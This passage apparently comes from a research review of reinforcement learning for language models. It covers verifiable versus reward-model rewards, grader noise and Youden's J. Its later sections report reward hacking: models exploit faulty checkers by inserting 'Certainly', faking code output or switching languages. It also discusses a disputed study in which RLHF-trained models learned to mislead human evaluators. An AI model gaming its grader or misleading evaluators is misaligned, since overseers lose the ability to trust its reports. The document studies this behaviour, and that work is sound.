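| Chat | Reward model | 61.2 | 79.4 | 79.2 |

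Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval 2, tests replies to open-ended requests. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a language model, judged how often each trained model's replies beat those from an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length.

### Dividing the AlpacaEval gap

The usual comparison sets the math run with a checker against the chat run with a reward model. Here it gives a gap of 31.3 points on AlpacaEval 2. The run that used the reward model on math prompts makes it possible to divide this gap:

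$$
\underbrace{61.2-29.9}_{\text{gap: }31.3}
=\underbrace{(34.3-29.9)}_{\text{reward changed, on math prompts: }4.4}
+\underbrace{(61.2-34.3)}_{\text{prompts changed, under the reward model: }26.9}
$$

Changing the reward accounts for 14% of the gap and changing the prompts for 86%.

The 14% applies only to math prompts, however. On web prompts, the same change of reward adds 12.7 points, 8.3 more than on math prompts. This difference is the interaction between prompts and reward. The gap can also be divided by changing to web prompts before changing the reward. Going from math to web prompts with a checker adds 5.2 points, changing the reward on the web prompts adds 12.7, and going from web to chat prompts adds 13.4. The total is again 31.3, but because of the interaction, the reward's share is 41%.

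Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward matters more when responses to the prompts can differ in more than their final answer. Two correct answers to an economics question can differ in how well they explain it, while correct solutions to a competition problem may be much alike.

Two further runs used an equal mixture of math and chat prompts. In one, the reward model scored both halves, and in the other, it scored the chat half while the checker scored the math half. The first run scored 54.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and the second 46.5. This 7.5-point difference is larger than the 4.4 points above, although the reward changed on only half of the prompts. The comparison is slightly confounded because, in the run with two rewards, the researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the checker's scale. On Arena-Hard the two runs were almost equal, at 76.6 and 76.3.

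The runs scored about the same on MATH-500, leaving little difference to attribute to prompts or rewards. The four runs on math and web prompts scored between 77.6 and 79.8, and the chat run scored 79.2. Changing the reward lowered the score by 1.0 point on math prompts and raised it by 1.0 on web prompts. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so these differences are too small to rank the runs.

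The chat run's result is still striking, since only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by cause. Format errors were rare even before training, so better formatting doesn't explain the improvement, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of problems before training to 20.0% after the chat run. But the study has no run with random rewards, so it cannot show how much of the improvement required an informative reward of either kind.

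The checker had a small advantage on other tests. Averaged over three years of AIME problems, accuracy was 14.3% for the math run with a checker, 12.5% for math with the reward model and 11.7% for chat. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, replacing the checker with the reward model lowered the score by 3.5 points with math prompts and 6.1 with web prompts.

### How stable the split is

On AlpacaEval, the chat run's median reply was 729 tokens long, compared with 434–440 for the two checker runs. Without the adjustment for length, the gap between the chat run and the math run with a checker is 38.0 points instead of 31.3, and changing the reward accounts for only 2.4 of those 38.0 points. On Arena-Hard, adjusting for both length and formatting reduces the gap from 15.2 points to 14.2, so longer and more heavily formatted replies explain little of the chat run's lead on that test.

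The choice of judge matters more. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the AlpacaEval replies, the math run with a checker scored 8.9 and the chat run scored 21.9. The chat run still scored higher, but the gap shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0. Gemini did not judge the math run with the reward model, so it is unknown how much of the smaller gap comes from the prompts and how much from the reward.

Yin and colleagues also repeated the chat run with two smaller reward models. These runs scored 54.0 and 53.5 instead of 61.2, still far above the checker runs. But changing the reward model moved the score by up to 7.7 points, more than the 4.4 points from replacing the checker on math prompts. All three reward models were trained on the same preference data, so this check is weak evidence about reward models with different preferences.

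The same three runs on other models allow the AlpacaEval split to be recalculated:

| Model | Math, checker | Math, reward model | Chat, reward model | Gap | Due to reward | Due to prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 29.9 | 34.3 | 61.2 | 31.3 | 4.4 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 35.6 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 28.0 | 3.5 | 24.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.3 | 29.9 | 35.1 | 11.8 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

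The larger Qwen model gives nearly the same split as the smaller one. On Meta's Llama model, the reward accounts for more than half of the gap. Besides having a different maker, Llama had already learned to follow instructions before these runs, unlike the Qwen models, and started at 20.8. On Arena-Hard, the prompts account for most of the gap even with Llama (14.5 of 18.7 points). Both factors therefore matter for open-ended requests in all three models, but their shares of the gap vary.

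These results also depend on when training stops. After 10 of the 15 passes through the prompts, the gap on the main model was 15.4 points, and the reward accounted for 1.1 of them. The gap doubled over the last five passes, mostly because the chat run improved from 45.1 to 61.2 while the math run with a checker barely changed. A chat run with 1,000 prompts, and correspondingly fewer updates, reached 34.8, about the same as the full math run with the reward model.

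Random variation is harder to assess, since Yin and colleagues repeated only one of these set-ups, the mixture of math and chat prompts under the reward model, with a second random seed. The two runs scored 52.5 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval 2. If the other set-ups vary equally little, chance can't explain the 26.9-point difference and probably doesn't explain the 8.3-point interaction. The 4.4-point difference is less certain. Two runs are too few to measure the variation well, and other set-ups may vary more. On MATH-500 the two runs differed by 2.0 points, almost as much as the range among the four runs on math and web prompts.

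### What changed along with the prompts and rewards

The math and web prompts included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, while the chat prompts did not. Some of the 26.9 points may come from this instruction rather than from the subject. The instruction cannot explain the whole difference, because web prompts had the same kind of instruction as math prompts and still gave 13.5 points more under the reward model. Adding the instruction to chat prompts, or removing it from math prompts under the reward model, would measure its effect.

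The two checkers were of different kinds and also scored differently. The one for web questions deducted half a point if it found no final answer. Running that checker on the math prompts would show how much of the 8.3-point interaction comes from the checkers.

The reward model's scores may also have reflected correctness, since a strong language model can often identify correct solutions to competition problems without the answer key. Yin and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why the reward model worked so well on mathematics. If they are right, the near tie on MATH-500 shows that a good reward model can replace a checker on problems it can assess accurately, and the difference could return with a weaker reward model or harder problems.

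The models trained on single replies of at most 3,072 tokens and did not use a separate thinking mode, so the results may not carry over to long reasoning or to agents that act over many turns.

### Reasoning before a chat reply

Bhaskar and colleagues trained chat models to write a plan and then a reply, with a reward model scoring only the reply. For each of these reasoning models, they used the same prompts, reward model and algorithm to train a partner that replied directly. Most of the reasoning models first learned the required format from about 6,000 examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their partners learned from the same examples with the reasoning removed. The table shows the reasoning models' average lead over their partners on three chat benchmarks.

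| Starting model | Lead before reinforcement learning | Lead after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with examples | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with examples | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with examples | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with examples | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no examples | −0.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no examples | −1.0 | 5.5 |

Reasoning models finished ahead in all six pairs. Long reasoning can therefore help with chat, even though no program checks the result. In the first two rows, however, the reasoning models already led before reinforcement learning, and their lead then shrank. The last two rows are the clearest evidence that training with a reward model can make reasoning useful, because neither model started with a lead.

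Performance also depended on which part of the output the reward model scored. Bhaskar and colleagues kept the prompts and reward model the same but scored the reasoning together with the reply instead of the reply alone, and the first model's average over seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4.

Another of their experiments conflicts with Yin and colleagues' result on mathematics. They trained one copy of the Llama model in the first row on chat with the reward model and another on mathematics with a checker. MATH-500 accuracy rose from 18.8% to 19.4% with chat training and to 24.7% with math training. For the partner that replied directly, accuracy rose from 13.0% to 18.8% with chat training and to 21.5% with math training. Chat training therefore produced about a tenth of the gain from math training in the first model and about two-thirds in its partner. The two groups used different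 models, algorithms and versions of the reward model, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear, but chat training does not always improve mathematics as much as math training does.

The effect of math training on chat also seems to depend on the starting model. In the main experiment by Yin and colleagues, math training raised an untuned model's AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9. The score fell from 29.7 to 28.5 for the Llama model that Bhaskar and colleagues had already trained on examples, and rose by only 2.5 points for the instruction-tuned Llama in the other study. This is probably because training on almost anything teaches an untuned model to give a complete reply and stop. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the untuned Qwen model's responses hit the token limit, compared with 3.2% after math training with a checker.

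### Bringing a checker to open-ended prompts

Yin and colleagues did not train on chat prompts with a checker providing the reward, so their conclusion that gains on open-ended tasks require a reward model rests on checkers that grade a final answer, which most chat requests don't have.

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* avoids this problem by having the model choose between two existing responses. The researchers made about 20,000 such questions from records of human or model preferences. They compared training a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on these questions with ordinary reward-model training on the same prompts. The model's average score over seven open-ended benchmarks was 32.66 before training, 33.85 after reward-model training and 35.60 after multiple-choice training.

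The paper's headline gain is larger, at 3.29 points rather than 1.75, but that comparison changed both the prompts and the rewards. The reward-model run used a broader set of prompts, and the multiple-choice run combined its own questions with 5% of that set. On a model without built-in reasoning, the gain in the same comparison was only 0.50 points.

The experiment is better evidence that practice at judging responses can improve writing, and the 1.75-point gain does not measure the effect of a checker on writing. Practice at choosing a letter made the model's responses very short, so the researchers added a small reward-model term on 5% of the prompts to restore their length. The multiple-choice run also used the two responses and the recorded preference, which the reward-model run did not. To test whether this extra information explained the gain, the researchers trained another copy directly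 on the preferred and rejected responses, and it scored 33.77. That makes the extra information a less likely explanation, though learning from other models' texts may be a poor way to use it.

A closer approach to the missing cell keeps the chat format. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, start with reference responses to open-ended prompts. A language model lists the key points in each reference and picks out keywords for them. It also writes small programs that check features of style, such as length and formatting. During training, no language model has to grade anything. For each key point, a program compares the sequence of keywords in the reference, $K_z$, with the sequence in the new response, $K_y$:

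$$
\text{score}=\frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of }K_z\text{ and }K_y}{\max(|K_z|,|K_y|)}.
$$

Suppose the reference contains "passport, visa, insurance, vaccine" in that order and the response contains "passport, insurance, visa". At most two keywords appear in the same order in both, such as "passport" and "visa", so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. The content reward is the average score across key points, and the final reward is the mean of the content and style rewards.

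Jiang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models on 10,000 prompts with GRPO and varied the reward. The alternatives included the 8-billion-parameter reward model that Yin and colleagues used and a language model with a rubric for each prompt. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Reward on the same chat prompts | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.8 | 2.1 |
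| Random | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Word overlap with the reference (BLEU) | 14.4 | 19.9 |
| Rubric and language-model judge | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| Reward model | 22.4 | 32.8 |
| Keyword and style checks | 23.7 | 33.6 |

The checks did at least as well as the reward model. Their leads of 1.3 and 0.8 points are too small to mean much without repeated runs, but they also led by 2.3 and 2.5 points on the average of five open-ended benchmarks. Open-ended gains therefore don't always require a reward model. The conclusion by Yin and colleagues would be more accurate if it said that checking only a final answer gives limited gains on chat. The gap between BLEU and the keyword checks supports this, since both automatically compare outputs with a reference but measure different things.

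However, the checks depend on GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the reference responses and produced the keywords and style programs, so the checks reward resemblance to a stronger model's work. Training the two models only to imitate references for the same 10,000 prompts gave 22.0 and 30.0. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the references, with reinforcement learning adding a little more. A reward model doesn't need a reference for each prompt, so the two runs differ in the information they use as well as in the type of grader.

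### From short answers to proofs

Another way to separate reward from subject is to stay within mathematics and move to answers that are hard to check. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, do this with an algorithm called JEPO. It needs a reference answer but no program to decide whether another answer is equivalent. The model writes $n$ different pieces of reasoning, $c_1,\dots,c_n$, and the algorithm calculates how probable each one makes the reference answer $a^*$:

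$$
R=\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,c_j)\right).
$$

Each reasoning attempt's credit is $R$ minus the same quantity computed without that attempt. Suppose one attempt gives the reference answer a probability of 0.8 and three others give it 0.2. The average is 0.35. Leaving out the first attempt lowers the average to 0.2, so its credit is $\log 0.35-\log 0.2$, or about +0.56. Leaving out one of the others raises the average to 0.4, so each of them gets about −0.13. A second part of the update trains the model directly to produce the reference answer after its reasoning.

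On test problems from MATH, where answers are short, JEPO did about as well as reinforcement learning with a checker. Tang and colleagues then used a set of problems where at least 40% of the answers were in forms the checker could not handle, such as long expressions with conditions. When the checker alone judged the results, JEPO improved more slowly than training with the checker. When a language model also judged the answers the checker had rejected, JEPO did slightly better, especially on the problems the checker couldn't handle. Training with the checker also improved results on those problems, so a reward that covers only part of a data set can still help with the rest.

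Full proofs had no checker, so this design also lacks a comparison with checker training. Formal proofs in Lean could be checked, but using them would change the format. Tang and colleagues compared JEPO only with supervised fine-tuning on the reference proofs, and found that JEPO made the reference proofs in the test set more probable. That does not establish that the model wrote more correct proofs, because the two measures do not always rise together. In the experiment with partly checkable answers, checker training had raised accuracy without making the reference answers more probable. The part of JEPO that imitates the reference was also essential for proofs. Without it, progress stopped at a worse level, whereas on MATH a small weight on that part had worked best.

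Later results cast doubt on how much the reasoning contributes when answers are long. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared JEPO and several similar rewards on short mathematics answers, proofs and general instructions. Rewards based on the plain probability of the reference answer failed on long answers because that probability is almost zero. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59, but a 300-token proof has one of about 2 in 100 trillion. Their logarithms are −0.5 and −31.6, which still leaves differences to learn from.

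On short answers, training with the logarithm matched or beat training with a checker. On proofs and general instructions, it only matched supervised fine-tuning, and the models nearly stopped reasoning before they answered. The reasoning also shrank at first on short answers, but it then recovered. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to keep the reasoning long with a length reward or a KL penalty, but performance got worse.

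The proofs and the short answers were both mathematics and had the same kind of reward, but the results for the proofs resembled those for the general instructions. Subject matter cannot explain that pattern. The length of the reference answer is a more likely cause, although proofs also differ from short answers in difficulty and in how many responses are acceptable.

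## Adding known errors to a grader

Replacing a checker with a reward model or a set of keyword checks changes several things at once, including how often the grader errs, which text it scores and what information it has. To change only the errors, researchers choose tasks with a check they trust, such as programming problems with tests, and falsify a known share of the results during training. They then evaluate the trained model with the unaltered check. By varying the share of falsified results, they can change how verifiable the reward is while keeping the prompts, starting model, graded part of the response and benchmark the same.

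### Error rates and J

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right responses that it rejects. Youden's index, $J$, combines them:

$$J=1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}.$$

Suppose the FPR is 0.2 and the FNR is 0.3. The grader then gives the point to 70% of right responses and 20% of wrong ones, so their average rewards are 0.7 and 0.2. The difference, 0.5, is $J$. A perfect grader has a $J$ of 1. When $J$ is 0, the reward carries no information about correctness, as with a coin toss or a grader that accepts everything. When $J$ is negative, wrong responses earn more on average than right ones.

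Accuracy is a poorer guide than $J$. If one response in ten is right, a grader that rejects everything is 90% accurate, but its $J$ is 0 and a model can learn nothing from its rewards.

### Slower learning or reversed learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how random grading errors should affect GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, $p$ is the probability of a wrong response to a prompt, and it changes over time as

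$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every term on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction. Wrong responses become rarer if $J$ is positive and more common if it is negative. At zero there is no systematic change. As long as $J$ is positive, errors should slow learning without changing where it ends, and Rad and colleagues estimate that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

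That estimate is rough because errors also change $\sigma(p)$. With the rates in the example above, the equation gives a twofold slowdown when half of the responses are wrong, about threefold when 10% are wrong, and ninefold when 1% are. The slowdown grows late in training because the noisy checker still rejects 30% of the right responses, and these false rejections outnumber the few remaining failures.

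To test the prediction, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, falsifying the test results for each response independently. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table gives averages over five runs.

| $J$ | FPR | FNR | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
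| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The order fits the prediction, and the model improved clearly only when $J$ was positive. The collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly severe for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model got worse, it wrote longer responses, which the software scored as zero if they ran past the token limit. Those zeros would add false negatives and lower $J$ further.

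Training stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind the clean ones, so the experiment does not show that they eventually reach the same accuracy. The theory also makes an exception for training with a KL penalty. In that case, the model settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance, so a lower $J$ means lower final accuracy however long training lasts.

The two runs with a $J$ of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and the paper concludes that false positives tend to do more damage than false negatives. This may be true only of hard problems. According to the equation, if every problem had the average starting success rate, the run with only false negatives would learn more than twice as fast at first. Right responses are rare at that stage, and a high FPR gives many wrong responses the same point, which makes the right ones harder to distinguish. Once most responses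 are right, the run with only false positives would learn faster.

### Flipping a whole group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) mainly studied a coarser kind of error in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. With probability $p$, their software reverses the test results of every response in a GRPO group, and otherwise it changes none of them.

The effect on the advantages is easy to derive. Each reward $r_i$ becomes $1-r_i$, so the group's mean $\bar r$ becomes $1-\bar r$, while the standard deviation $s$ stays the same. The new advantage is

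$$A_i'=\frac{(1-r_i)-(1-\bar r)}{s}=-\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}=-A_i.$$

Averaging over flipped and unflipped groups gives

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i']=(1-p)A_i+p(-A_i)=(1-2p)A_i.$$

If $p$ is 0.2, four out of five visits to a prompt push the model in the right direction and one pushes it in the wrong direction, so the average push is $1-2p$, or 60%, of the clean one. This factor equals $J$ because both error rates are $p$. The average push stays in the right direction as long as $p$ is below 0.5.

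The actual training departs from this exact scaling in two ways. First, clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently once a token's probability has moved far enough. Second, the software never falsifies the 0.25 penalty for responses without a code block, so training still favors responses with code when $p$ is 0.5.

### How much noise the coding model tolerated

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems from MBPP, each with three tests, and evaluated it on 90 others. The reward was the share of tests passed, and the software drew new errors each time a problem recurred. The table gives the average score at two fixed points late in training, which avoids picking each run's best score.

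| Groups flipped | $J$ | Runs | Mean score | Difference from clean, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4 | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

Scores stayed within one point of clean training at every error rate tested up to 20%, and fell steeply from 40% onward. But the intervals are consistent with larger losses, of nearly 3 points at 20% and more than 4 at 5%. They cover only the variation between runs on the same 90 problems, so other problems could give different results. At 50%, the mean score was below the model's 0.487 before training, and the runs varied so much that the interval extends beyond the range of possible scores.

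The damage at 40% also depends on the measure. The share of problems solved in one attempt peaked at 75.6%, compared with 81.4% for clean training, but with 16 attempts both models solved 89.4%. The model trained with noise could apparently still find the solutions, but less reliably.

The same $J$ can reduce the gain from training by very different amounts in different studies. At 0.7, the model that Rad and colleagues trained lost 2.2 points of an 8-point gain. Flipping 15% of groups also gives a $J$ of 0.7, but the model that Plesner and colleagues trained lost only 0.5 points of a gain of about 40. Slower learning matters more if training stops while the model is still improving, as it did in Rad and colleagues' study. Part of the 40-point gain may also have been unaffected by the noise. Before training, the model often ran out of tokens before finishing its code, and it learned to finish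 from a penalty that the noise didn't change.

Added errors can also differ in which results flip together. Plesner and colleagues compared four error structures at the same 10% rate, mostly with one or two runs each. The table gives the best scores for Qwen3 8B and for GLM4 9B, a model from another developer.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
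| All results in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors shared by the whole group lowered performance by 0.5 to 1.4 points, while errors made separately for each response lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6. This is probably because separate errors create reward differences between equally good responses. If all 16 responses pass every test, flipping every reward leaves them equal, but flipping just one gives a correct program an advantage of about −3.9. Such errors average out over many groups, but they make each update less reliable.

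They also tried unequal false positive and false negative rates, again with one decision for the whole group. A false negative decision fails every response and a false positive decision passes every response, so both remove the signal without reversing it. Swapping the two rates therefore changes almost nothing, so this experiment cannot show which kind of error is worse.

A small check outside programming used GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Qwen3 8B scored 0.540 before training, 0.600 after clean training and 0.603 after training with 30% of groups flipped. This is weak evidence that the tolerance extends to other domains, because the check used a different training algorithm and only one run per setting. Testing the same error rates in two domains could show whether grading errors matter more in one of them.

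### Two language models as graders

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for training on the tests with no added errors. With the smaller grader, the score peaked early and then fell, while the scores the grader gave kept rising.

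Both graders recognised more than 90% of the correct results, but a smaller share of the results that the 4-billion-parameter grader accepted were correct. This difference cannot be attributed to the grader alone, because each grader judged a different model's programs, and a model that writes worse programs gives its grader more chances to accept a wrong one. There was also only one run per grader.

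The noise experiments give a rough scale for these scores, but the scale depends on how the errors are structured. A best score of 0.871 falls between the results for flipping 30% and 40% of whole groups, but it is also slightly better than the results for flipping only 10% of responses or test results separately. Describing a grader as "equivalent to 35% noise" therefore means little without specifying the kind of noise.

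### Correcting for known errors

If developers know the error rates, they can try to compensate for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proposes two corrections. The backward correction replaces the reward $r$ with $(r-\text{FPR})/J$, and the forward correction replaces it with $r-(1-\text{FNR})$. The following example applies both with an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.3.

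| Method | Value if accepted | Value if rejected | Average for right responses | Average for wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Backward | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Forward | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

The backward correction restores the averages that a perfect checker would give, but it needs both error rates and becomes unstable when $J$ is small. The forward correction needs only the FNR, and on average it works by discouraging wrong responses.

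Both corrections only shift or rescale the rewards, so GRPO's usual standardisation within groups would cancel their effect on the advantages. The corrected runs therefore omit this standardisation. They then differ from the uncorrected runs in more than their use of the error rates, which makes the benefit harder to interpret. A run with uncorrected rewards and the same fixed scale would help separate the two changes.

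In one test, the FPR was 0.2 and the FNR was 0.05 or 0.45, depending on the answer format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training. Training without correction lowered the average to 17.6%, while training raised it to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. The drop does not fit the prediction by Rad and colleagues, because $J$ was at least 0.35 for every format.

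The gains were smaller with the natural errors of a rule-based checker. To estimate the false negative rate, the researchers sent about a tenth of the answers the checker rejected to a small language model for a second opinion. When they restored the reward for answers this model accepted and also applied the forward correction, average scores rose by 1.4 to 2.4 points on four models. Using the second opinions without the correction lowered the average on three of the four.

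Noisy rewards can also harm performance outside the training subject, which even an accurate test on that subject would miss. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 73.9% of a set of school science questions correctly both before mathematics training and after training with clean rewards, but only 43.9% after training with noisy rewards and no correction. Both corrections prevented this loss.

### Random and persistent errors

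The flips in the first two studies are random. They depend on whether a response is right, or on a draw for the whole group, but not on how the model writes, so a model cannot learn to cause them. A persistent error recurs whenever a response has a particular feature, so a model can learn to cause it by producing that feature. The faults that Xin found in mathematics checkers, such as rejecting a right answer because of a full stop, are persistent.

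Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both kinds on one task, adding and subtracting decimals. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with a perfect checker and with deliberately faulty ones.

| Fault in the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
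| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Progress stops early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Progress stops early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

Persistent false negatives did limited harm because the models could avoid them. When the checker rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Persistent false positives did more harm. Under the "Certainly" fault, the model added the word to reasoning that was mostly sound. Under the "python" fault, it wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports accuracies of 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault.

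Error rates measured before training did not predict these outcomes. Random errors leave $J$ unchanged throughout training, but with a persistent false positive, the model's learning can lower $J$. When the checker accepted close answers, the FPR rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps, so almost every response earned the point and the reward no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Accepting close answers on only one side of the right one halved the range of wrong answers that passed and so lowered the initial FPR, but the models ended up worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided fault taught the models to aim too high or too low.

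For faults triggered by particular words, the outcome depended mainly on how common the wording was before training and on whether responses containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Common wording that went with bad responses led to collapse, while rare wording usually disappeared before it could do harm. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to keep accuracy rising under the faults that had stopped progress early, but preventing collapse required using it on one step in two.

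Models don't always learn to exploit a grader's persistent errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP problems, using either the original tests (about three per problem) or about 100 extra ones. The original tests consistently accept some wrong programs, which inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new problems, the model trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the one trained with extra tests, and the analysis makes a gap above 0.75 points unlikely. Wrongly accepted programs also did not become more common during 400 steps of training. One plausible reason is that each gap in the tests was specific to one problem, so a trick that exploited it didn't help on others. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still learn tricks that work across problems.

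This result also qualifies the MBPP noise experiment, which used the original tests as its "clean" check. That check's true $J$ was therefore below 1 even with no added noise. All the runs shared this fault, so the comparison between noise levels still holds, but the scores overstate how many programs were correct.

Wrong answer keys are another persistent error that a model cannot trigger at will. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a study by Zhu and Kang that replaced reference answers with the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. The forward correction failed even with the true error rates. Tolerance of random errors varies by model. In a study by Lv and colleagues, also covered in the survey, a Qwen model still scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with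 75.9% without errors, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

Tolerance of random noise therefore does not show that training on unverifiable tasks is safe. The graders for those tasks are mostly reward models and language-model judges. Their errors depend on the text, and a model can learn to exploit them. Without a trusted check, nobody can measure $J$ during training, and a rising training score could mean either that the model is improving or that it has found a blind spot in the grader. Adding noise also does not change what the check covers, so experiments that flip the results of programming tests do not show what happens when a grader ignores half of what makes an essay good.

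The noise experiments weaken the explanation that checkers succeed because reinforcement learning needs almost error-free rewards. If a model trained on a judge's verdicts programs worse than one trained on test results, the pattern of the judge's errors may matter more than their number. A matched control could test this by training one model on the judge's verdicts and another on test results randomly falsified at the judge's false positive and false negative rates, updated as those rates change. Any difference between the two models would then come from which responses the judge gets wrong.

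## Weak and strong judges on the same tasks

Researchers measure how much a model exploits a real judge's errors by training it with that judge and scoring it with a better measure withheld from training, such as an answer key, a full set of tests or a panel of stronger judges. If the training score keeps rising while the withheld score stalls or falls, the model is probably exploiting the judge's errors, a form of reward hacking. Some studies also train a second copy of the model on the same prompts with a stronger judge, so the subject matter cannot explain a difference between the copies.

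### Evaluators with three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human evaluators and two tasks with known answers. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every available test (34 on average).

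The researchers sampled 250 questions per task and collected the models' outputs from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges did not know which model had produced an output.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
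|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it shows that the errors became more convincing. With two possible answers per question, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. Evaluators spent as much time on the later outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, so lack of effort doesn't explain the change.

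People usually call both tasks verifiable, but they usually associate this failure with human feedback. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. By the definition used here, the reward is verifiable but has poor coverage.

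Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people evaluate the results on 160 of the 250 questions. This time, correctness improved, and the acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than before. For programming, the main change was using the full set of tests instead of two, so better coverage probably explains the improvement. For the questions, the reward also no longer depended on the argument, which evaluators often found unconvincing, and they often marked themselves unsure.

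The size of these effects is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and attribute much of the result to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. Wen maintains that the set-up was realistic, according to a commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. The critics agree in *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans* that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The percentages in the table are therefore poor guides to ordinary RLHF, and the case that this incentive exists rests more on later work.

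### Two judges and one rubric

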